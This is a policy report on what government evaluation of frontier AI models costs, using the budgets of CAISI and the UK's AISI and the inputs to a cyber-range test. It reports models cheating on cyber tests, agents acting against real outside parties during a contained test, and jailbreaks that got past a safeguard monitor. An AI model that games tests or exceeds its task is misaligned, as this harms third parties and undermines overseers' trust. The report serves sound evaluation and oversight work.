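# What credible government evaluation of frontier AI models costs, and how to estimate it

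## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what they are given to spend

A government AI evaluation body is a public office that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, behavior or safeguards, including the analysis of the results. It might measure how far a model can get through a cyberattack without human help, or how easily a user can get past a model's refusal to explain how to make a pathogen. AI companies also test their own models, but they profit from releasing them, and much of the expertise on weapons is inside government.

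The United States and the United Kingdom have the two best-known bodies. The American one began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though American budget papers still use "CAISI". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered agencies that year to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI". The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI.

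Nobody has settled what such a body should cost. Published annual figures for CAISI alone run from $10 million to $850 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to put the centre into law, told a House committee in June 2026 that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The range is wide partly because people disagree about how much testing is enough, and partly because it combines different kinds of figures: a legal ceiling, a loan, a request that Congress has not granted, and an outsider's estimate of need.

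### What the two bodies do

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for possible backdoors. It develops evaluation methods and carries out evaluations with other parts of government, including the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Its other tasks are writing guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and representing American interests abroad. CAISI's budget therefore covers more than evaluations, and the official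 figures do not separate out the share spent on them.

CAISI cannot approve or block a model. Developers give it access by agreement, and neither they nor other federal offices are legally required to act on its findings, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, though Transformer says it has more influence inside its own government. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This may suggest that AISI finds more, but developers choose what to include in their documentation, and CAISI may pass its findings to other agencies instead.

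Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The ratios are compatible because the Associated Press counted $10 million for CAISI and Transformer about $15 million.

CAISI also went through two directors between April and the autumn, and in November the head of NIST was filling the post. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If one office pays evaluators and another directs them, outsiders will find it harder to work out the cost of evaluation from a budget line.

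### The vocabulary of cost

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* itemises a proposed expansion of CAISI and gives figures for most of the inputs that any cost estimate needs.

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time for a year, so a post filled partway through the year counts as less than one FTE. NIST asks for 34 new posts, including five AI evaluations scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. It counts them as 25 FTE in the first year because it deducts 25% for the months when posts are vacant during recruitment. The same deduction cuts the salary bill from $4.95 million to $3.71 million.

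The fully loaded cost of an FTE includes salary, benefits, premises and administration. Most of the scientists and engineers in the request would earn either $143,913 or $169,279. Benefits add 37% to the salary bill, bringing pay and benefits to about $203,000 per FTE, and the fully loaded cost is higher still because it includes premises and administration.

Dividing the whole $16.05 million increase by 25 FTE gives $642,000 per FTE, but pay and benefits make up only 32% of the increase. The rest includes $2.96 million for research and development contracts, $2.13 million for other services from outside government, $1.83 million for equipment, and $1.92 million for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges. An estimate that only multiplied staff by pay would miss about two-thirds of what NIST thinks the expansion requires.

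Fixed costs stay the same however many models a body tests, at least over some range. They include management, secure premises, and much of the work of building an evaluation suite, a reusable set of tests for one kind of risk. Variable costs, which rise with each additional model, include computing and the hours staff spend running tests and reading the results. When some costs are fixed, doubling the number of models can less than double the total cost.

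With an extra $16 million, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, and without it four. Its targets for 2029 are twelve and five. Each additional report would therefore cost about $4 million in 2027 and, if the increase stays at $16 million, $2.3 million in 2029. Neither figure is the cost of an evaluation, because the same staff also do work that leads to no published report. The number of published reports has also become a poor measure of output. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, although NIST does list one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

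Set-up costs, which are paid once or rarely, include recruiting a team, buying the first equipment and building the first tests. Running costs recur every year. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between fixed and variable costs, but rent on a secure room is both fixed and recurring. In the first year, new equipment raises spending while unfilled posts lower it. Once all 34 posts were filled, salaries would be $1.24 million a year higher than NIST's first-year figure, and benefits at the same rate would add almost $500,000 more.

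A budget request is the president's proposal to Congress. An authorisation is a law that establishes a programme or permits its funding, often up to a stated sum, but it supplies no money. An appropriation is the law that lets an agency spend. Different committees handle authorisations and appropriations, so a centre can be authorised to receive a large sum but get no money, or it can be funded every year without a statute of its own, as CAISI has been.

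Even an appropriation can differ from the year's spending. NIST's whole AI programme, which includes CAISI, received $51.0 million for fiscal 2025 and committed $38.2 million of it. For fiscal 2026 it received $56.0 million and planned to commit $70.0 million. A cost estimate based on one year's appropriation can therefore be off by about a quarter in either direction.

### What Congress has granted

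The US fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. President Trump signed the act that covers NIST on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The joint explanatory statement, in which the two chambers tell agencies how to divide the act's money, allots "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for work through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Later accounts often drop the "up to" and report that CAISI has $10 million a year, although the statement sets that amount only as a maximum.

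CAISI has also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects. Transformer adds half of the loan to CAISI's other funding and counts about $15 million for the year. Including the loan gives a better estimate of what the centre can buy in 2026, but a worse one of what the government has decided to pay for each year, because the loan runs out.

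### What others have proposed

For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked for more money for CAISI, but sources differ on the total. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by NIST's budget and policy directors, shows CAISI's funding rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives $27 million. The budget submission supports the lower figure, with an existing base of $11 million and an increase of $16 million. The extra $1 million in the slides looks like an inflation adjustment. Funding for NIST's AI programme would rise to $73.0 million, which is $17.0 million above the $56.0 million that Congress enacted for 2026, but only $16.05 million above that base after NIST has adjusted it for inflation. The slides appear to attribute the full $17.0 million to CAISI.

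NIST assigns $11 million of the new money to rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million to research and published evaluations. This is the only programme increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million and reduce quantum science and biotechnology by about a third each. The request is thus good evidence of the administration's priorities, but weaker evidence of what adequate testing costs, because NIST drew it up under a shrinking total budget.

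Congress is considering two authorisation bills. The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 to advance Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient", offered an amendment for $100 million a year and withdrew it, Roll Call reported. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want to risk delaying the bill. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He gave much the same reason for both withdrawals, which was that the right number was not yet clear.

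Transformer traces the $20 million to a procedural rule rather than a count of tasks. Under that rule, a bill cannot authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that at this level CAISI could do roughly what it does now, but somewhat more of it and somewhat better.

The $100 million figure comes from a separate, wider bill, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had circulated as a discussion draft but not introduced when Transformer described it in mid-2026. The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department, and have it license and oversee independent organisations that audit AI models. Some of the difference between $20 million and $100 million therefore reflects this additional work.

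In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories, including the Institute for Progress, asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI but did not specify an amount.

### Where fiscal 2027 stands

Congress had not passed a regular appropriation for fiscal 2027 by the end of November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own bill on 12 November, but that text is still a draft for markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

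The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* lists $1.3 billion for NIST as a whole, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion. Neither summary has a line for CAISI. This does not mean that CAISI would get no money, because its 2026 amount appeared in the explanatory statement, which is much more detailed than a summary.

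Both totals exceed the $854 million request, but the House's extra money would not go to the part of NIST's budget that pays for CAISI. According to Gates and Szakal, the House bill adds $275 million for local projects that members have chosen and restores $175 million for a manufacturing programme that the administration wants to end. It provides $725.4 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, $3.8 million less than the request. If the House also wants to spare quantum science or biotechnology from the requested cuts, it will have to find the money within that total, and could take it from the CAISI increase.

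Meanwhile the government runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds agencies at existing funding levels. The House cleared it on 1 September, and it expires on 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Members of Congress expected another stopgap, lasting until February or March 2027 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). CAISI would then probably spend close to half the fiscal year at 2026 funding levels, whatever Congress decides afterwards.

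The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills for Congress. When a bill authorises a stated sum, the office normally assumes that Congress will appropriate that sum and then estimates how quickly the agency will spend it. If it applied this method to the AI Security and Innovation Act, the office would take the $20 million a year as given and would not independently assess whether it is enough.

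### The figures side by side

Outsiders have tried to estimate directly how much money is needed. The Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, based their estimates on tasks and staff. The figures of $26 million, $84 million and $67–155 million come from estimates of this kind, while the $850 million figure comes from comparison with other organisations. These estimates and the official figures measure different things, so agreement between two of them proves little. For example, the $26 million estimate and the $27 million request support each other only if they cover the same work.

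| Annual figure for CAISI | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026, in force | How much of its AI money may NIST spend on CAISI? |
| About $15 million | The appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | How much cash does CAISI have in 2026? |
| $20 million | Authorisation in a bill that a House committee has advanced | How much can the bill allow under the House ceiling? |
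| $27 million ($28 million in NIST's slides) | Administration's request for fiscal 2027, not enacted | How far does the administration want to expand CAISI? |
| $100 million | Authorisation in a discussion draft | What would the sponsors allow for a centre with wider duties? |
| $26 million; $84 million; $67–155 million | Outside estimates from tasks and staff | What would a chosen programme of work cost? |
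| $850 million | Outside estimate by analogy | What would CAISI spend if its budget resembled that of other organisations? |

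## What makes an evaluation credible, and which requirements cost money

How much a government body needs to spend on evaluations depends on how credible they have to be. An evaluation is credible if even someone who distrusts the developer has good reason to believe its result.

An evaluation must meet eight requirements to reach that standard. The evaluator must be independent of the developer and have adequate access to the model. It must also put serious work into elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's full ability. The tests must cover several risks and be repeated often enough to support a statistical conclusion. The evaluator must deliver results in time to be useful, handle dangerous material securely, and be free to report what it finds.

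Most of these requirements need money for staff, tests and computing, but money does not give an evaluation body the legal right to see a model, protection from political pressure or permission to publish.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar list for private auditors of AI companies. Their eight principles include independent experts, deep but secure access, rigorous methods and clear reporting. They go further by asking auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and to keep monitoring it, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They also want auditors to state how much confidence each audit supports.

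### Independence and access

Independence from the developer costs money because the evaluating body has to pay for its own staff, tests and computing. Brundage and colleagues also call for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods when people move between companies and auditors. Waiting periods would probably make recruitment slower and more expensive, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them.

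According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by AI companies or by outsiders they choose. That account overlooks CAISI and AISI, but both test by agreement, so a developer can refuse. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, finance them through an opt-in industry fee and assign them to companies, so that no company could pick a lenient one.

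A budget offers less protection from politicians. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because of the White House's antipathy toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. ABC News reports that in November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be right, in which case CAISI would have more money but less credibility.

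Access also depends on goodwill. AISI has several times CAISI's budget but no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Later in September, the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

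People disagree about how much access auditors need. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors typically spend a few weeks sending inputs to several versions of a model and reading its outputs and written reasoning. They can switch some safety filters on and off, but they take most of what the company tells them at face value. The group considers this the peak of current practice and wants the leading companies to move soon to the second level, where auditors work for months, see samples of training and testing logs and records of computing use, and interview staff. The group considers the top two levels, which involve years of oversight and checks against deliberate deception, not yet feasible.

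Developers already give some testers more access than the public gets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, AISI could read the reasoning of the automated monitor that blocks unsafe answers, the exact wording of the monitor's policy and its verdicts in real time. OpenAI called similar access for private testers "unprecedented". Such access still covers only one product, and it would not reveal an undisclosed model or a gap between the company's policies and its practice.

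How much access a body needs therefore depends on the question. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack mainly requires a version that does not refuse. Checking whether the company is telling the truth about its safety work requires documents and interviews, which developers have reasons to guard because they contain trade secrets and security details. Public access is not enough even for some questions about the model alone. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use.

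### Elicitation, coverage and repeated runs

A test can only set a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 card that more prompting, additional training or longer runs could bring out abilities that neither it nor its outside testers saw. When AISI tested the earlier GPT-5.5, it allowed up to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt at a narrow hacking task and 100 million for each attempt on a simulated network. Performance was still improving at those limits, according to OpenAI's card for that model. An evaluator that could afford only a tenth as much computing would probably have reported weaker abilities.

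Elicitation also takes staff time because cheating can make a model's score too high. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, attempted to cheat in 12% of samples in cyber tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks that models can complete alone, detected so much cheating that it did not consider its result robust. Staff have to read enough of the records to tell whether the model solved a task or exploited a bug in the test.

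Each additional risk needs its own tests and specialists. One of the biology tests in the GPT-5.6 card has 350 questions on laboratory problems, written and reviewed by virologists with doctorates. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the test, also recruited 36 virology experts to provide a human baseline, and they averaged 22.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. Without the human scores, nobody could say whether 55.5% is alarming. This expertise helps little in testing for cyberattack or sabotage of safety research, both of which AISI tested in the same model. The cost of covering a risk is mostly fixed, while elicitation must be redone for every model.

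Repeated runs matter because the same model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. AISI gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. Even a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the two models were equally able. OpenAI's earlier card reported one success in ten for GPT-5.5 on what appears to be the same simulation.

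The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts and about four times as much computing. For a model that succeeds about half the time, ten attempts give a 95% margin of roughly 31 percentage points either way, and forty give about 15.

Ruling out an ability takes even more runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete a second simulated network in all ten attempts. A model with a success rate *p* fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 26% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures don't rule out a success rate of about a quarter. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, so a small budget for repeated runs especially weakens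 reassuring results.

### Timing, secure handling and reporting

To deliver results before release, an evaluator needs staff and computing available when a model arrives, so it has to pay for some capacity it does not always use. OpenAI gave four private testing organisations access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026 and dated its system card 9 July. Those five weeks would have been too short for an evaluator to recruit staff and test the model before release.

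Secure handling requires isolated computers, protected premises and people with security clearances. The evaluation material can include working attack code, and the model itself can create security problems. During a task that was impossible to complete, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in AISI's systems.

Reporting costs little beyond the time needed to write up the results and remove dangerous details. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would meet most of the need for secrecy while still letting outsiders see the result.

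### A body that only reruns the developer's tests

Repeating a developer's tests is cheap because the developer has already built them. Brundage and colleagues include it at their second level because it can reveal that a company reported only its favourable results, but it cannot find weaknesses the developer never looked for.

For example, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. With the best jailbreak from this search, the model completed 10% of the tasks in a hacking test while the safeguards were running. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none with the same jailbreak. An evaluator that only reran this jailbreak on the final system would have reported that the safeguards held.

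AISI devised its own attacks and found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Real attackers would probably need longer because, unlike AISI, they could not see the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The new information came from tests that OpenAI had not designed. A body that only reruns the developer's tests checks whether the developer reported its results honestly, so its budget should not count as the price of an independent evaluation.

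### A body that finishes after release

An evaluation finished after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it, but it can still be useful to others. For example, CAISI's published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helped businesses judge whether to use them. When a foreign model is released without notice, testing it afterward is usually the only option.

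What a test result can change after a model's release depends on who controls the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which in effect forced Anthropic to take them off the market, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Nobody can recall a model whose files the public has already downloaded. Testing after release can still produce credible evidence about a model, but a budget for it does not cover the extra capacity needed to test before release.

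### A body that may not publish

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The GLM-5.2 assessment that NIST lists may have been an exception to the pause. In November, ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing.

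Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June. He supported the administration's security aims and the NSA's role, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had warned American businesses about flaws in Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible". ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

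The rules for testing are also secret. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats in Congress were still demanding answers in October. The administration later declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

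There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers. Secret results can also be fully credible to the officials who read them, though CAISI's do not seem to have influenced them much. Transformer reports that the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's ban, and that its evaluations had little effect on the outcome. An evaluation gives people who cannot read it no reason to trust a model, and they also cannot tell whether the centre is spending its money well.

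### Why the system cards list AISI's findings and not CAISI's

The contents of the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable are consistent with Transformer's comparison. OpenAI's card has four sections on AISI's work, covering cyberattack, sabotage of safety research, how easily people can monitor the model, and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also has four sections on AISI's tests. Neither card has a section on CAISI's tests.

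OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, did have one. OpenAI gave CAISI a near-final version of the model and another version that refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on hacking challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, though CAISI's experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI also tested biological abilities. The card's cyber section gives none of CAISI's scores, while its section on AISI gives scores, margins of error and computing limits.

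CAISI's annual funding did not change between April and July, so lack of money does not easily explain why it disappeared in that period. Lack of access is also an unlikely reason in the case of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released widely only after weeks of government testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model first, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Neither of the two bodies has legal authority over developers, so that does not distinguish them either.

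The halt to publication fits the timing best, at least for GPT-5.6. Anthropic dated its card 9 June, the day news of the halt broke, and CAISI may instead have tested Mythos and Fable too late for inclusion. Money may still explain a narrower difference in the GPT-5.5 card, where CAISI measured what the model could do and AISI also attacked its safeguards, since a larger staff makes it easier to do both. Testers find most of the weaknesses that such cards list by attacking safeguards. However, three cards are a small sample.

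### Three levels of evaluation

A cost figure means little without a stated level of credibility for the evaluation. The levels below adapt those of Brundage and colleagues to a government body that tests models.

| Level | Work | Access | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Existing tests for one or two risks, with few repeated runs, over days or weeks | The model, and ideally a version that refuses less | The body found no obvious danger; skilled elicitation might still find one |
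| Full evaluation | The body's own tests for several risks, serious elicitation, attacks on safeguards, and enough runs to state a useful margin of error, all before release | Several versions, their written reasoning, and details of the safeguards | An estimate of what this model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
| Standing oversight | Full evaluations, plus checks of the developer's own tests and practices that continue after release | Logs, internal documents and staff interviews across the company's main models | A judgement on whether the company's safety claims are true |

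CAISI's work on GPT-5.5, as OpenAI described it, went somewhat beyond screening. AISI's work on GPT-5.6 came close to a full evaluation, though some of its results came from only ten attempts. Neither body has the powers that standing oversight would need.

An estimate should also state who will see the results, because secrecy greatly limits who can rely on an evaluation, even though it hardly changes the cost. If developers cooperate, a government evaluator with more money can move from screening to full evaluation. Standing oversight would require not only money but also a law, or contracts that developers could not easily leave.

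## What one evaluation consumes

In November 2026 AISI tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model released later that month, could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). That covers only the model's usage. AISI also had to build the network, contain the model, work out how it got in and write up the results, and most of that is staff time.

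Comparing these inputs requires a price for an hour of work. NIST's request for CAISI implies about $203,000 in pay and benefits per FTE, or $98 an hour over the 2,080 paid hours in a year. The true cost is higher because this rate leaves out premises, administration and time off. British pay also differs, so the rate can be used to compare the inputs to AISI's work but not to estimate what AISI spent.

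### Building the test

AISI's early cyber tests were mostly "capture the flag" challenges, in which the attacker looks for a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. They are cheap to grade because a computer only checks whether the string is right. AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem explained the weaknesses of these challenges in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). Most use a few Linux servers that can all reach one another, with few false leads and no defenders watching for intruders. Players also post solutions to public challenges online, so a model may have seen them in training.

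A cyber range is a simulated network built to resemble a real one, with several operating systems, firewalls between its parts and software that detects attacks. AISI found that most existing ranges suited either human trainees or older kinds of AI. Software can generate ranges automatically, but it is poor at scattering related clues across a network as a real company's documents would, so AISI decided to build its own. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were rare because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks. An evaluation body that wants those people has to outbid their current employers or borrow them.

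Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Earlier AISI ranges had a weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy had no planted route.

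One person working on the range for five months would cost about $85,000 at NIST's rate, as much as roughly 500 median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. A team of four would cost about $338,000. These figures exclude SpecterOps' fee, the NCSC's time and the servers.

The range still had mistakes after five months of work. Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that a router error let the model start from a better position than AISI intended. AISI also turned off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well with its virtual machines, the simulated computers that make up the range. Both problems made the network easier to attack than its design suggests. A budget for a range should include staff time for more checking, since a faulty range can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

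A range covers only one part of one risk. In a review of its first year, AISI wrote that it had spent "thousands of hours" building its evaluation suites, which covered cyberattack, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. If the total was 5,000 hours, the work would cost about $490,000 at NIST's rate. This estimate is a poor guide to the cost of replacing those suites now, because the early tests were much simpler than Zero Energy.

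### Human comparison scores

Evaluators can get a human baseline almost free from public hacking challenges, because hundreds of people may have tried them and the organisers record how long they took. A private challenge, kept secret from the models, has no such record, so the evaluator has to pay skilled people to attempt it.

The price of expert work depends on how long the task takes and how scarce the skill is. Three specialists each spending two weeks attacking a cyber range would cost about $23,000 in pay and benefits at NIST's rate, and outside contractors would probably charge more. The 36 virologists who answered SecureBio's questions each needed expertise in a narrow field, but answering questions takes far less time than attacking a network.

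An evaluator pays to collect human scores once for each test and can reuse them for every model evaluated on it, unless the test changes substantially.

Three specialists are also too few to show how people in general would do. They can establish that a task is possible and roughly how long it takes, which is often enough for a cyber range. Measuring how much a model helps an ordinary person requires many more participants.

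### Runs and elicitation

Each attempt by each model adds to the usage cost. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. The cost works out to about $2.30 per million tokens. The older GPT-6 Astra had a median run time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. It solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra test from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take almost eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. Parallel runs require either several copies of the network or one that several agents can attack without interfering with one another. A short testing window therefore raises equipment costs even when token costs stay the same.

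At $168 each, 12 runs cost about $2,000. If all 12 succeed, we can be 95% confident that the model's true success rate on this range is above 78%. Showing with the same confidence that a success rate is below 5% would take 59 straight failures, which would cost about $9,900 at the same price per run. The actual cost would probably be higher, since a model that succeeds can stop early while one that fails may continue to its token limit. If every run reached 100 million tokens, the limit AISI used for simulated networks when it tested GPT-5.5, the total would be about $13,600.

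These sums are still small compared with the cost of the range, but they grow with the number of tasks. A suite of 50 tasks as long as Zero Energy, with ten attempts at each, would cost $84,000 per model.

Elicitation adds staff time. Ghanem described two kinds that AISI's cyber team used. In one, a specialist works through a hard task with the model, giving hints to see what it would need to succeed. In the other, the specialist plays an attacker of limited skill, asks the model how to achieve some harmful effect and follows up on any worrying answers. Both can reveal an ability that the automated tests were not designed to find, though neither produces a score. Two specialists doing this for two weeks would cost about $16,000.

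AISI acknowledged that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve the Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. These gaps hardly matter for a model that already succeeds every time. But GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, and AISI would need the missing tests to conclude that it probably cannot succeed, rather than only that it did not succeed in these conditions.

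### Reading the transcripts

Every run leaves a transcript of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the replies it received. In a run of 73.1 million tokens, much of the total is probably earlier text that the model processed again at each step. Even if nine-tenths of it were repetition, the rest would be about 5.5 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need nine working weeks to get through that, at a cost of about $36,000, more than 200 times what it cost to produce.

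Evaluators therefore use software to find the parts of a transcript that need a person's attention. They can divide a task into checkpoints to see how far the model got, or have a second model summarise where the first got stuck. AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps staff follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Someone still has to judge the difficult cases. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) describes a round of AISI's cyber tests with 475 runs for each of five models, in which all five models attempted to cheat. Reviewing each run for just half an hour would take 238 hours and cost about $23,000 per model. Software can reduce that work, but the evaluator has to check a sample by hand to learn how often the software misses something.

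Interpreting the result also takes specialist judgement. Readers cannot tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 that the router error occurred or that nobody was defending the network. Zorz lists other limits: the network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, and AISI had disabled the model's safeguards. AISI nevertheless judged that the results supported OpenAI's rating of the model's cyber ability as "Critical". That judgement requires people who know how real companies' networks differ from the simulation, and they are the same scarce specialists who can build a range.

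### Secure containment

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Agents working on a simulated network had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations outside the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full capabilities. Both were common practice. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm.

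A rare failure can require staff to check every run that might contain one. The agents had gone beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs, but staff checked all 122, using automated scanning and expert review. They also notified the people and companies affected, began looking for similar behavior in past evaluations and planned an outside review by METR.

The pause that followed probably cost more than the review. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its evaluation work around 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident. Several AISI teams worked on the new safeguards with help from the NCSC. At NIST's rate, every ten people working on them full time for nine weeks would cost about $350,000. AISI also lost the results it would have produced in that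 time.

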